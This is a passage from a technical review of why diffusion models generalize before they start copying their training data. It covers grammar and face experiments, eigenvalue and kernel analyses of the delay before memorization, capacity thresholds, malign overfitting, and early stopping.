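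Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of 1,024 strings. The networks' outputs stayed close until τ_mem, then diverged sharply. Since the rules are known, it is clear that both networks had first learned the same incomplete version of the grammar. The two CelebA models may have produced similar faces with mismatched parts for the same reason.

The grammar experiments are only partly comparable to photographs, because the layers of their networks match the levels of the tree and photographs have no such clean levels. Favero and colleagues expect natural data to show a smoother progression. But *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that models of web text and of ImageNet photographs also produced samples that were coherent locally but not globally.

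The variety of a training set, as well as its size, limits what a model can infer. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on pictures that combined four shapes with eight colours, leaving out some of the 32 combinations. Adding new combinations helped the models draw those still missing more than adding further pictures of combinations already present. A model may therefore learn less about global structure from a large collection of near-identical scenes than from a smaller, more varied one.

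### Typical examples are copied first

Favero and colleagues gave every rule for a symbol the same probability, so no string was more typical than another. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used a similar grammar but gave the rules at one level unequal probabilities. In some runs, the four possible replacements for a symbol had probabilities of about 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The training set held 20,000 strings of 16 symbols, which was enough to learn the grammar. About 6.4 billion strings were valid, so chance matches with the training set were negligible.

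Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings at each checkpoint and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings made by common rules appeared earlier, on average, than strings made by rare ones, except when the unequal rules were at the root of the tree. One might expect the reverse, because once a network knows the common patterns, unusual examples cause most of the remaining error and so have a large influence on training. Repetition cannot explain the result, because every training string was unique. Removing duplicates from a dataset therefore doesn't protect all its examples equally.

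Before it produced whole copies, the model had begun to reproduce halves of training strings. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues had to allow for halves that match by chance. Suppose a model copies a half from the training set with probability a and otherwise picks a valid half at random. If a fraction f of all valid halves occurs in the training set, the share of generated halves that match is a + (1 − a)f, so

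a = (share − f) / (1 − f)

For example, if 20% of valid halves occur in the training set and 30% of generated halves match training halves, *a* is 12.5%. In the experiment, *a* increased before whole copies appeared, and it increased fastest for halves made by the most common rule. A model can therefore do substantial partial copying while its copy rate is zero.

Without this correction, a count of familiar parts proves little. Wang and colleagues found that their models' new valid images consisted mostly of pixel groups from the training set, and concluded that the models were recombining memorized groups. But only 2,048 groups of 12 pixels satisfy the rule, and the 4,096 training images contain 12,288 such groups, so most valid groups occur somewhere in the training set. For groups of up to 12 pixels, a perfect generator would have given much the same result. Wang and colleagues also found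 that late in training, but before τ_mem, even new valid images moved closer to their nearest training images, which is better evidence of an early pull towards the training data.

The distribution of the data also affected how fast the model memorized the training set as a whole. Copying came later when rare examples made up more of the set, and later still when the variation was near the top of the tree. The model learned to produce valid strings at about the same time regardless. So variety in whole scenes may widen the generalization window more than variety in small details.

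### Overuse of common patterns as copying starts

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also compared how often the model used each rule with how often the rule occurred in the training set. The match improved early in training, then worsened as copies began to appear. The model used the most common rule too often and rarer ones too little. They call this shift towards common motifs "slop". The share of valid strings dipped during the same phase, but recovered later when copies, which are always valid, replaced the faulty strings.

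They suggest that the network stores training examples in neurons that had supported the rarer rules. The dip was smaller in larger networks, which fits this explanation because they have more spare capacity. But the researchers did not track individual neurons, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Wang and colleagues also saw a small dip in valid images when copying began.

The effect matters for early stopping because safe and unsafe checkpoints can be close together. The held-out loss generally began to rise before the model started overusing common rules, so stopping when the loss was lowest would usually have avoided the problem. Stopping slightly later would not have, and a developer who rarely saves checkpoints could miss the right one. The copy rate would give little warning, because the overuse begins while whole copies are still rare.

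Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the same order in a 109-million-parameter network trained on 10,000 CelebA faces. They used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, to estimate how common each face's combination of features was. The network copied training photographs with common combinations earlier than those with rare ones, and the faces it generated became more typical before copying took hold. This evidence is less direct than the grammar results because the attributes of the generated faces were a classifier's predictions.

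A smaller network, with 63 million parameters, started copying later but spent longer overproducing common features. Its FID rose during this phase, while the larger network's did not. Using a smaller model to reduce copying may therefore make images less varied for a longer part of training.

The dip and recovery in valid strings resemble the rise and second fall of FID in Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 run. They may also help resolve the disagreement over whether FID is best or worst around τ_mem. Both findings could be right if samples are best when the training and held-out losses separate and worst slightly later, as copying increases. Network size cannot fully explain this pattern, because FID also rose in Favero and colleagues' network of 0.5 billion parameters. Measuring how often common and rare features appear in those runs, alongside FID, would show whether the same shift caused the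 changes in FID.

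## Mathematical models of why copying comes late

In several models simple enough to solve, copying comes late because gradient descent quickly fits what the training examples have in common and only slowly fits what is particular to each one. Fitting these particulars takes longer as the training set grows.

### Fast and slow directions

Take a loss that depends on one number a and has the form ½λ(a − a*)², where a* is the best value and λ is the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent moves a towards a* at a speed proportional to λ times the remaining distance. Starting from a = 0, with small steps and a suitable unit of time, this gives

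a(τ) = a* (1 − e^(−λτ))

So by time τ, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λτ) of this component. A quadratic loss in many parameters splits into independent components of the same kind, one along each eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Each component's curvature λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

Suppose the structure shared by all examples has eigenvalue 1 and the structure specific to individual examples has eigenvalue 1/n. The table shows how much of each the model has learned at different times.

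| Time τ | Shared structure | Sample-specific, n = 1,000 | Sample-specific, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The time needed to learn a share q of the sample-specific part is −n ln(1 − q), which is proportional to n for any q. τ_mem should therefore grow linearly with n however it is defined, but with a different constant for each definition. If the held-out loss starts to rise once the model has learned 1% of the sample-specific part, and copies appear at 50%, the two events occur at about 0.01n and 0.69n. This fits the consistent lag that Bonnaire and colleagues measured between the losses separating and the first copies appearing.

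In this example, the model learns 99% of the shared part by time 4.6 and 10% of the sample-specific part by time 0.105n. With fewer than about 44 training examples, the second time comes before the first, so there is no generalization window.

According to the formula, the model starts learning the sample-specific part at the first step, rather than at τ_mem. Early stopping keeps the share it learns small but not zero.

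### Why a jagged function takes longer to learn

The example assumes that the sample-specific part has a small eigenvalue. One reason to expect this is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. A gradient step that corrects the output at one input also shifts the output at nearby inputs. These corrections reinforce each other when the errors at those inputs have the same sign, and largely cancel when the sign alternates over short distances.

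At low noise, the empirical score varies rapidly while the population score does not, as in the example of the two points on a line. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the long delay before copying to this rapid variation, which they expect to be strongest at low noise and large n. Spectral bias explains why copying comes late but not, by itself, why the delay is proportional to n.

### A network with a frozen first layer

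Bonnaire and colleagues derived the proportionality for a network with one hidden layer. For a noisy input x with d dimensions, the network computes the score as

s(x) = A φ(Wx/√d) / √h

Here h is the number of hidden units and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The matrix W keeps its random starting values, so each hidden unit is a fixed random feature of the input. Training changes only A, which gives the network p = dh trainable parameters. The data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and the network works at a single noise level.

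Because the score is linear in A, the denoising loss is quadratic in A, and the formula for fast and slow directions applies exactly. The learning speeds depend on the matrix

U = (1/n) Σᵢ E[φᵢ φᵢᵀ]

where φᵢ is the list of hidden-unit values for a noisy version of example i and E is an average over the noise. The time needed to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to (h/d)/λ. Bonnaire and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for large networks with more hidden units than examples and many more examples than dimensions:

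| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | Learning time | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | h/d | Independent of n | Training and held-out loss fall together |
| n | h/n | Proportional to n/d | Training loss falls, held-out loss rises |
| h − n − d | Small and constant | – | None |

The two groups of eigenvalues that affect the losses correspond to τ_gen and τ_mem. Their sizes follow from how the hidden units respond to an input. Part of the response is linear in the input and lies in the same d directions for every example, so the contributions of all n examples add up and the eigenvalues for this part do not shrink as n grows. The rest of the response behaves like a list of h random numbers, drawn separately for each example. When h is much larger than n, these lists are nearly perpendicular, so each example has a direction almost to itself. Each list has a squared length proportional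 to h and a weight of 1/n in the average, which gives an eigenvalue of order h/n.

Once n approaches h, the lists overlap and the smallest eigenvalue is no longer proportional to 1/n. Beyond that point, the network has too few hidden units to memorize its data.

Bonnaire and colleagues also trained such networks numerically, with d = 100, h = 6,400 and n between 400 and 3,200. The losses fell together and then separated at the predicted times. During the first stage, the squared distance to the true score fell to a plateau roughly proportional to 1/√n. More data thus made the learned score more accurate inside the window without changing when the window opened.

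In the mathematical model, neither the time when the network starts to generalize nor the time when it starts to copy depends on its width h, because the factor 1/√h in the formula for the score cancels the effect of adding units. In the U-Net experiments on faces, doubling the width halved both times. The model therefore matches the experiments on the ratio of the two times, which doesn't change with width, but not on how width affects each time.

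The model's simple data limits what it can explain more than its frozen layer does. The data are Gaussian, so their population score is a linear function of x and the network has almost nothing to learn in the first stage. The model can therefore explain a delay in copying, but not how long a network needs to learn what a face looks like.

The same timing appears when these assumptions do not hold. Besides the U-Net, Bonnaire and colleagues trained all the layers of a network of about 100,000 parameters on an eight-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. They knew the true density, so they could estimate how far the model's distribution was from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence fell almost to zero after a time that did not depend on n, then rose along with the copy rate after a time proportional to n.

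### The pull towards each training point

Favero and colleagues derived the linear law without assuming Gaussian data or random features. They assume that the model learns by kernel regression, where the kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at the input x′ changes the output at the input x. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression if their starting weights are scaled so that training barely changes them. In this "lazy regime", the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed during training.

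Let e(x) be the difference between the empirical score and the model's output at x. Under gradient descent with small steps, it changes as

de(x)/dτ = −∫ K(x, x′) e(x′) p̂(x′; σ) dx′

where p̂ is the mixture of n Gaussian bumps around the training examples. The right-hand side has eigenfunctions, which play the part of the eigenvectors above. The model learns an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ in a time of about 1/λ.

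Favero and colleagues write the empirical score as the population score plus a remainder. When the noise width σ is much smaller than the distances between training examples, the empirical score near example yᵢ is −(x − yᵢ)/σ², a pull towards yᵢ. At distance σ from yᵢ, this pull has strength 1/σ. The population score is smooth and much weaker there, so the remainder consists mainly of strong, short-range pulls, one around each training example.

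To find out how fast the model learns such a pull, Favero and colleagues use test functions they call scorelets:

ψ(x) = u · (x − yᵢ) R(‖x − yᵢ‖/σ)

Here u is a direction of length 1, and R is a smooth cut-off that makes the function zero beyond a few noise widths. A scorelet is positive on one side of the training example, negative on the other, and zero everywhere else. A scorelet is not itself an eigenfunction, but one can compute the average eigenvalue of the eigenfunctions it contains, weighted by how much of each it contains. The calculation has two parts:

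- The squared size of the scorelet, averaged over the noisy training data, is of order σ²/n. The function has values of order σ, and only one bump in n contributes.
- The numerator of the average is the double integral of ψ(x) K(x, x′) ψ(x′). Both x and x′ must lie in the same bump, which contributes a factor of 1/n². For nearby points, Favero and colleagues assume that the kernel is K(0) − C r^ν, where r is the distance between x and x′. The constant K(0) drops out because the positive and negative halves of the scorelet cancel. What remains is of order σ² · σ^ν / n².

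Dividing the second by the first gives an average eigenvalue of order σ^ν/n and therefore

τ_mem ≳ n/σ^ν

The exponent ν describes how sharply the kernel peaks when its two inputs are equal. A kernel with a rounded peak, such as the random-features kernel, has ν = 2. The neural tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, has a pointed peak and ν = 1. Halving the noise therefore doubles the bound for the ReLU network and quadruples it for random features. For the population score, the relevant eigenvalues approach fixed values as n grows, so τ_gen stays the same.

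The result is a lower bound because it rests on an average. Some eigenfunctions in the scorelet must have eigenvalues at or below the average, so the model needs at least the inverse of that average to learn the slowest of them, and could need much longer. The average also limits how much of the scorelet the model can learn early, which the bound on the slowest eigenfunction does not. If a scorelet were the whole target, the model could learn at most a share τ times the average eigenvalue of its squared size by time τ, since (1 − e^(−λτ))² is never larger than λτ. With an average of order σ^ν/n, that share stays small until τ is comparable to n/σ^ν.

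Favero and colleagues checked the scaling with a ReLU network of 8,192 hidden units, trained at one noise level on Gaussian points in 64 dimensions. With 128 points, the losses separated at a time proportional to 1/σ, as the bound predicts for ν = 1. At a fixed noise level, this time was proportional to n. Both results also held when they scaled the starting weights so that the hidden units changed substantially during training, a case the kernel argument does not cover. Switching from SGD to Adam, with the largest stable learning rate for each, changed the constant but not the proportionality to n.

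### Several noisy versions of each image

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the slow directions to the way diffusion models reuse their data. Ordinary regression has one target for each training input, while a diffusion model trains on many noisy versions of the same image. Their kernel model trains on m fixed noisy copies of each of n examples, again at one noise level. The case m = 1 is ordinary regression, and a very large m approximates normal diffusion training.

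The learning speeds depend on the Gram matrix, which lists the kernel for every pair of the nm noisy inputs. When n is much larger than d, the matrix has d large eigenvalues of order nm/d, whose eigenvectors follow the principal directions of the data. If m is greater than 1, it also has a second group of d eigenvalues, of order m, whose eigenvectors depend on how the noise in one copy of an image differs from the average noise in the other copies. The learning time for an eigenvalue λ is nm/(dλ), so the model learns the first group in a time that does not depend on n and the second in a time proportional to n/d.

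The number of noisy versions of each image, m, cancels from both times, which bears on whether repetition causes copying. Training on several versions of an image creates the slow directions, but in this model the number of versions hardly affects how many steps the network needs to learn them.

Urfin and colleagues also tested whether the slow directions cause copying. In a model of CelebA photographs that used a kernel derived from a convolutional network, they kept only the r largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Raising r moved the model from generalizing to memorizing. They found the same two groups in U-Nets whose features changed during training, where a penalty aimed at the second group suppressed memorization. These results support the eigenvalue account more strongly than a match in timing does, since many mechanisms could produce a delay proportional to n.

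The solved models differ, however, on whether noise affects the window between generalization and copying. In the random-features model of Bonnaire and colleagues, the ratio τ_mem/τ_gen is the same at every noise level when h is much larger than n. The bound of Favero and colleagues implies that the window widens as the noise falls. For large m and low noise, Urfin and colleagues' formula for the slow eigenvalues gives a time proportional to n/σ², which agrees with Favero and colleagues' bound for smooth kernels. The small-network experiments also suggest that the window depends on noise, but testing this on photographs would require measuring the onset of copying separately at each noise level.

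### Overfitting without copying

The models so far treat the rise in held-out loss as the start of memorization. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, separate the two. They also study kernel models in the lazy regime, with n comparable to d and a separate model for each noise level, but they follow the learned scores through the sampler to find out what the model generates. They find three phases:

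- In the first phase, the model learns a linear score that reflects the covariance of the data, and it generalizes.
- In the second, the training loss approaches zero while the score at new inputs gets worse, but the model does not yet reproduce its training examples.
- In the third, the model reaches the empirical score and copies.

The second phase is possible because the empirical score near a training example has two parts:

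−(x − yᵢ)/σ² = −x/σ² + yᵢ/σ²

The first part, −x/σ², is the same linear function for every example, and the second is a constant that applies only near yᵢ. A kernel model can fit all its training data by learning the linear function and adding a narrow bump of the right height around each example. At a new input far from every bump, the model outputs only −x/σ², which would be the correct score if the input were pure noise. The sampler's path also misses the bumps, so a model can fit its training data almost perfectly without generating copies.

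The training loss can approach zero in this setting because, in high dimensions, a noisy input almost always identifies the training example it came from, and hence the exact noise that was added. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that the unavoidable error shrinks exponentially with the dimension d.

The second phase may explain the middle phase of Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 run, which also had a low training loss and poor samples. If so, an image network's denoiser in that phase should increasingly treat new noisy images as pure noise and return something close to the average image. No one has reported testing this prediction, and the theory leaves out too much to settle the question.

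The main limitation of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' analysis is that it leaves out the non-Gaussian structure of images. They prove that their models generate a Gaussian distribution, however complicated the data. They relate this to a known limit on kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. When the data has d dimensions, such a kernel can learn only the linear part of a function from about d examples, and learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so learning even a degree-two polynomial would take around nine million images, but the dataset has 60,000. Real diffusion models do far better, which they attribute to features that adapt during training, to architecture, or to data with few underlying dimensions.

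### Shared structure can be slow too

The division into a fast shared part and a slow sample-specific part is a simplification, because some shared structure also has small eigenvalues. A linear denoiser shows this with little calculation. Suppose the data have mean zero and variance λₖ along their k-th principal direction, and the denoiser multiplies the input along that direction by a number wₖ. Its expected error there is λₖ(1 − wₖ)² + σ²wₖ². Gradient descent from wₖ = 0 gives

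wₖ(τ) = [λₖ/(λₖ + σ²)] · (1 − e^(−2(λₖ + σ²)τ))

The first factor is the value in the best Gaussian denoiser. At σ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 has a rate of 2.02, and one with variance 0.01 has a rate of 0.04, so the second takes about 50 times as long to learn. In photographs, high-variance directions mostly describe broad patterns of light and dark, and low-variance ones mostly describe fine detail. A linear denoiser therefore learns the broad patterns before the detail, even with unlimited data.

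In a real network, some regularities of the data may have eigenvalues as small as those of the sample-specific part. If the sample-specific eigenvalue is 1/n, a model trained on 1,000 examples learns a shared regularity with eigenvalue 0.001 only as fast as it memorizes. With 100,000 examples, it learns the regularity almost completely by the time it has learned 5% of the sample-specific part. More data can therefore improve the best checkpoint by giving the model time to learn slow regularities before it memorizes, as well as by making regularities easier to tell from chance. Favero and colleagues allow for slow regularities by defining τ_gen as the time to reach a fixed accuracy, not perfection.

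Linear networks also help assess another common simplification, that a diffusion model learns each noise level separately. Real diffusion models use one network for all noise levels, and the true score changes smoothly from one level to the next. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes this smoothness in an analysis of linear networks and in experiments, and reports that both smoothness and early stopping help prevent overfitting. Mathematical models that treat each noise level separately may therefore predict that copying starts earlier than it does.

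### Guarantees for a model that stops early

The eigenvalue models describe typical behaviour in special cases. A different kind of theory gives a guarantee on the error under weaker assumptions about the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models*, proved one for random-feature networks. They compare two training runs from the same starting point, one on n examples and the other, imaginary one on the full distribution. With h as the number of hidden units, the KL divergence between the true and the generated distribution is at most of order

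τ⁴/(hn) + τ³/h² + 1/τ

plus terms that do not depend on training time. The term 1/τ covers what the imaginary run has yet to learn, and it falls as training continues. The first two limit how far the real run has drifted from the imaginary one, and they grow. If h grows in proportion to n, the first term becomes τ⁴/n², and setting it equal to 1/τ gives the best stopping time:

τ ≈ n^(2/5), with an error of order n^(−2/5)

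The error does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, unlike in many general results on estimating a distribution. The proof requires data within a bounded region and a target score that random features can represent.

The stopping time grows more slowly than the measured onset of copying. With 32 times as much data, n^(2/5) increases by a factor of 4, while τ_mem increases by a factor of about 32. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error. Past n^(2/5), the guarantee weakens, but the samples may continue to improve. A developer who used the formula to decide when to stop would probably stop much too soon on a large dataset. *Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a stopping rule from kernel regression to networks trained by gradient descent. With this rule, the error in the score falls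 as fast as any method could guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested early stopping with a model trained on 1,000 numbers drawn from a distribution with two peaks 6 units apart. The KL divergence between the model's distribution and the true one reached its minimum at about epoch 800, then rose and began to oscillate. With the peaks 30 units apart, the model was best at epoch 100 but still poor, and longer training usually put nearly all the samples in one peak. This fits a second theorem, whose bound grows with the distance between the peaks. The rise in KL divergence shows that the model moved away from the true distribution, but Li and colleagues did not count copies, so it does not show that the model was memorizing.

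### Learning where the data lie

For photographs, the shared structure must include much more than a covariance. One proposal is that a model first learns which images are possible, and only later, if at all, how probable each one is. This proposal assumes that realistic images form a curved surface with k dimensions inside the much larger space of all pixel values.

Close to such a surface, the population score at low noise is approximately

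(nearest point on the surface − x)/σ²

plus a smaller term for how the density varies along the surface. At σ = 0.1, an input one noise width from the surface feels a pull of strength 10 back towards it, while the second term stays moderate. A rough estimate of the score can therefore contain the position of the surface and little else. A sampler that uses it moves each noisy input to the nearest point on the surface, which usually lies between training examples, so the result is both realistic and new. The empirical score also pulls inputs sideways, along the surface, towards the nearest example. In this picture, that sideways pull is what a model must learn in order to copy.

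Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, proved a version of this idea. They measure the smallest patch size at which every patch of the surface still gets a fair share of samples. For a training set of n examples on a k-dimensional surface, this size is about n^(−1/k), since smaller patches may contain no example. For a diffusion model with a coarse score at low noise, it is about n^(−β/(4k)), where β is the smoothness of the surface, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. With k = 8, β = 8 and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the size is 0.32 for the training set and 0.1 for the model, so the gaps between the model's samples are about a third as large as those in the training data. The theorem gives no such advantage if β is below 4.

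The theorem assumes an accurate score at high noise and a density along the surface that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. It concerns the number of examples, not training steps, so it does not predict τ_mem. Shen and colleagues also tracked training runs, in which the learned score quickly came to point towards the surface and the samples got closer to the surface while the copy rate was still low.

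If the surface is flat, the covariance of the data determines it, so this account agrees with the Gaussian stage seen early in training. Covariance alone doesn't determine a curved surface, and the theorem doesn't cover how long gradient descent takes to find one. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), memorization can begin before a model's samples collapse onto single training examples, when the model loses some of the surface's dimensions. The survey calls this geometric memorization. Samples would then vary in fewer ways than the data do, but a search for near-exact copies could still find none.

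## Explanations from capacity, step size and architecture

Slow learning alone would only delay copying, but other explanations imply that some diffusion models would never copy their data, however long they trained. The network may be too small to represent the empirical score, the training steps may be too large for it to settle on that function, or its architecture may rule the function out. These limits affect where training can end, and most of them do little to explain why a model that does copy generalizes first.

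### Too small to copy

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) give the capacity explanation in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. They argue that a diffusion model, unlike a classifier, can't both memorize and generalize, so it generalizes when it fails to memorize.

The best argument for this view is that the empirical score contains every training example, so representing it takes more capacity as n grows, whereas the population score stays the same. Ye (2026) proved in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* that a network implementing the empirical score must grow with the sample size, while a more compact network can represent the population score. In line with this, pruning (removing weights) made diffusion transformers copy less without making their images worse.

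Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used artificial data to find the threshold. The data came from K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, with variance s² in every direction. Their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, whose centres and common width are learned in training. It can represent the population denoiser when M = K. If M equals n, the number of training examples, the model can copy the data by placing one Gaussian on each example and shrinking them all to points.

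Buchanan and colleagues conjecture that for values of M in between, the outcome depends on which of two denoisers has the lower training loss. One is the population denoiser, and the other has stored M of the n examples and ignores the rest. In high dimensions, their losses exceed the minimum by about

- d s²σ²/(s² + σ²) for the population denoiser,
- C d s²(1 − M/n) for the partial copier, with C between 1 and 2.

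The partial copier makes almost no error on examples it has stored. For any other example, it returns either a stored example from the same cluster or an average of several. Two independent draws from a cluster differ by 2s² per dimension on average, which gives C = 2, and averaging many stored examples brings C down towards 1. The two losses are equal at

M* = n [1 − σ²/(C(s² + σ²))]

With s = 1 and C = 2, this is 0.96n at σ = 0.3 and 0.75n at σ = 1. In trained models, at least half the samples were copies once M reached about 0.8n, whatever the values of n, d and K. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weight of each noise level to match the measured thresholds, so the factor 0.8 is partly fitted. They predicted that the threshold would be proportional to n, and this also held in settings left out of the fit.

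*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* finds a similar threshold for the network with a frozen first layer and h hidden units. At the minimum of the loss, with unlimited noise draws per example, the held-out error is small when h is far below n and rises rapidly around h = n. This network has p = dh trainable parameters, and the training set contains nd numbers. In both models, copying becomes possible roughly when the network has as many trainable parameters as there are numbers in the training set.

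The evidence of copying in the frozen-layer network is less direct. The sampler started from training examples with added noise about half as large as the spread of the data. Over 50 noise draws per example, it often returned to a training example when h was larger than n and never did when h was smaller. Starting from pure noise is a harder test, because the sampler's path can miss the training examples.

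The model of Gu and colleagues has 56 million parameters, while the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on contain 154 million pixel values. Limited capacity could therefore explain why the model produced no copies after standard training. The comparison is crude, though, because images can be compressed, so a network need not store them pixel by pixel.

In the CIFAR-10 runs of Favero and colleagues, the network was large enough to copy its training data but generated new samples until τ_mem. Capacity can determine whether copying is possible, but the number of parameters doesn't change during a run, so capacity can't by itself explain why copying starts late.

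Experiments that compare models only at the end of training can confuse capacity with time. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a smaller and a larger U-Net on cosmological data. With 512 training examples, 34% of the smaller network's samples were new, against 17% of the larger one's. With 1,024 examples, the shares were 100% and 84%. These results are consistent with a capacity threshold that moves with network size, but they also depend on training time. The training budget was fixed, so the networks made twice as many passes over the smaller set, and the paper notes that this choice partly determines where the transition occurs. Larger networks also start copying sooner, which would produce the same pattern even if both networks could eventually memorize either set.

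### Why more parameters don't cure overfitting

In ordinary regression, going past the capacity threshold can be harmless. The held-out error peaks where the model is just large enough to fit its data, then falls again as the model grows, often to its lowest value. Urfin and colleagues investigated why this doesn't happen in diffusion models, which are also trained to minimize a squared error.

They trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 greyscale faces, for two million steps each. They also derived exact loss curves for the frozen-layer network on Gaussian data. In both cases, each of the n images was paired with m fixed noise patterns, giving nm noisy images with known answers. As before, m = 1 is ordinary regression and a very large m approximates normal diffusion training.

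For m above 1, the solvable model has three ranges of size:

| Hidden units | Held-out loss | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n | Falls to a minimum | Falls | Rises |
| Between n and nm | Rises to a peak at nm | Starts to rise | Rises to a peak |
| More than nm | Falls to a plateau above the earlier minimum | Rises, then levels off | Falls, then levels off |

The loss starts to rise near h = n for any m, but the peak moves with m. At h = nm, the network has dh weights, just enough to satisfy nmd conditions, one for each pixel of each noisy image. The U-Nets behaved similarly, with a peak near p = nmd parameters, or about 17 million for 2,048 faces with eight noise patterns each. Urfin and colleagues don't expect this count to hold for all networks, because convolutional networks reuse their weights and the conditions are strongly correlated.

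Bias here is the error that remains after averaging the outputs of models trained on different datasets, and variance is the scatter around that average. A training set with only one example shows why copying produces both. Suppose the data are standard normal numbers and the training set is a single number, y₁. The empirical denoiser returns y₁ whatever the input. At σ = 0.3, its average squared error on new draws is 2, which splits into

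- 0.08 that no denoiser can avoid,
- 1.00 of variance, because y₁ differs from one training set to the next,
- 0.92 of bias, because the average output over many training sets is 0 for every input, while the correct answer is x/(1 + σ²).

Very small networks also have a large bias, but theirs comes from being too simple, and adding parameters reduces it. The copier's bias comes from the loss it minimizes, so adding parameters increases the bias by bringing the network closer to the minimum of that loss.

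A large network can fit nm answers in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a smooth one. This tendency explains both the harmless and the harmful case. With one noisy version per image, a smooth function can fit all the answers and still give sensible outputs between them. When each image has many noisy versions, they form a cloud around it, and the answer for every point in the cloud is that image. Any smooth function that fits the whole cloud also maps nearby inputs to that image, as the empirical denoiser does.

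Urfin and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the loss on the training images with fresh noise, which shows how far a network is from the empirical score. This loss became very small in large networks, so they had not merely memorized the fixed noise patterns. They did well on the training images with new noise but badly on new images, which Urfin and colleagues call malign overfitting.

In the solvable model with m = 1, the held-out loss after the peak falls below its earlier minimum, as in ordinary regression. With m = 2, increasing model size already does some harm, and as m goes to infinity, the peak disappears and the loss rises without falling again. Normal training corresponds to an m of about 2,000. At that value, the U-Net count would put the peak for CIFAR-10 at about 300 billion parameters, far beyond the size of the models people train on that dataset.

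Malign overfitting is a reason to limit training rather than to use a smaller network or fewer noise patterns. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each network at its lowest held-out loss, using more noise patterns lowered that loss, up to about m = 16. A large network stopped early also had a lower held-out loss than every smaller network trained to the end. In the solvable model, a penalty on large weights, tuned separately for each size, had the same effect.

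The evidence on bias is weaker for faces than for the solvable model, because nobody knows the population score of photographs. Urfin and colleagues had to estimate the bias from the noise, which adds an unknown constant to the estimate. They found similar curves with a mixture of two Gaussians, whose score they could calculate.

Their runs also show that the capacity threshold depends on training time. The peak in held-out loss appeared only after many steps and moved to narrower networks as training continued. So a network that is too small to overfit in a short run may overfit in a longer one.

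### One function can't fit two targets

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* proves that the conflict does not depend on the type of network. The starting point is that no function can be close to two others that are far apart. If a and b are the empirical and population scores at some input, then for any output s

‖s − a‖² + ‖s − b‖² ≥ ½‖a − b‖²

In the earlier example with training points −1 and +1, the two scores at x = 0.3 and σ = 0.3 are about +7.7 and −0.28. Whatever the network outputs there, the squared distances from its output to the two scores add up to at least 32. As the noise shrinks, the scores move further apart, so the network can no longer have both a low training loss and a low held-out loss.

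The main theorem turns this into a requirement on the amount of data. Suppose the data lie on a surface with k dimensions inside a space of d dimensions, and σ is the lowest noise level in training. Under a standard weighting of noise levels, and for small enough σ, a model can be close to both scores only if

n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−k/2)

For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the formula requires more than six billion images if σ = 0.0005 and the surface has 30 dimensions. But this number is very sensitive to σ. At σ ≈ 0.0045, which corresponds to a cut-off the paper lists as common, 8σ√d is about 2 and the formula requires less than one image. The theorem proves that harmless overfitting becomes impossible as the noise goes to zero, but its constants are too loose to prove the same for CIFAR-10 at that cut-off.

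When a linear network is trained on fewer examples than the data have dimensions, the examples do not vary at all in some directions. In ordinary linear regression, the training loss does not determine how the network responds to inputs in these directions. Training usually sets the response to zero, which does little harm if those directions matter little for the answer. In diffusion training, the added noise extends in every direction, so the loss determines the response in all of them. Where the training data do not vary, the network learns to treat all variation as noise, and its score is −x/σ². If the true variance in that direction is 1, the correct score is −x/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.1, the network's score is −100x instead of −0.99x.

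Early stopping prevents the worst of this. In the same linear model, the score along such a direction after training time τ is

−x (1 − e^(−2σ⁴τ))/σ²

At σ = 0.1 and τ = 100, this is −1.98x, which is wrong by a factor of two instead of a hundred. The network approaches the harmful solution slowly, so the effect of capacity and fit depends on training time. But the delay in this formula depends on the noise and not on n, so the formula doesn't reproduce the linear growth of τ_mem with n.

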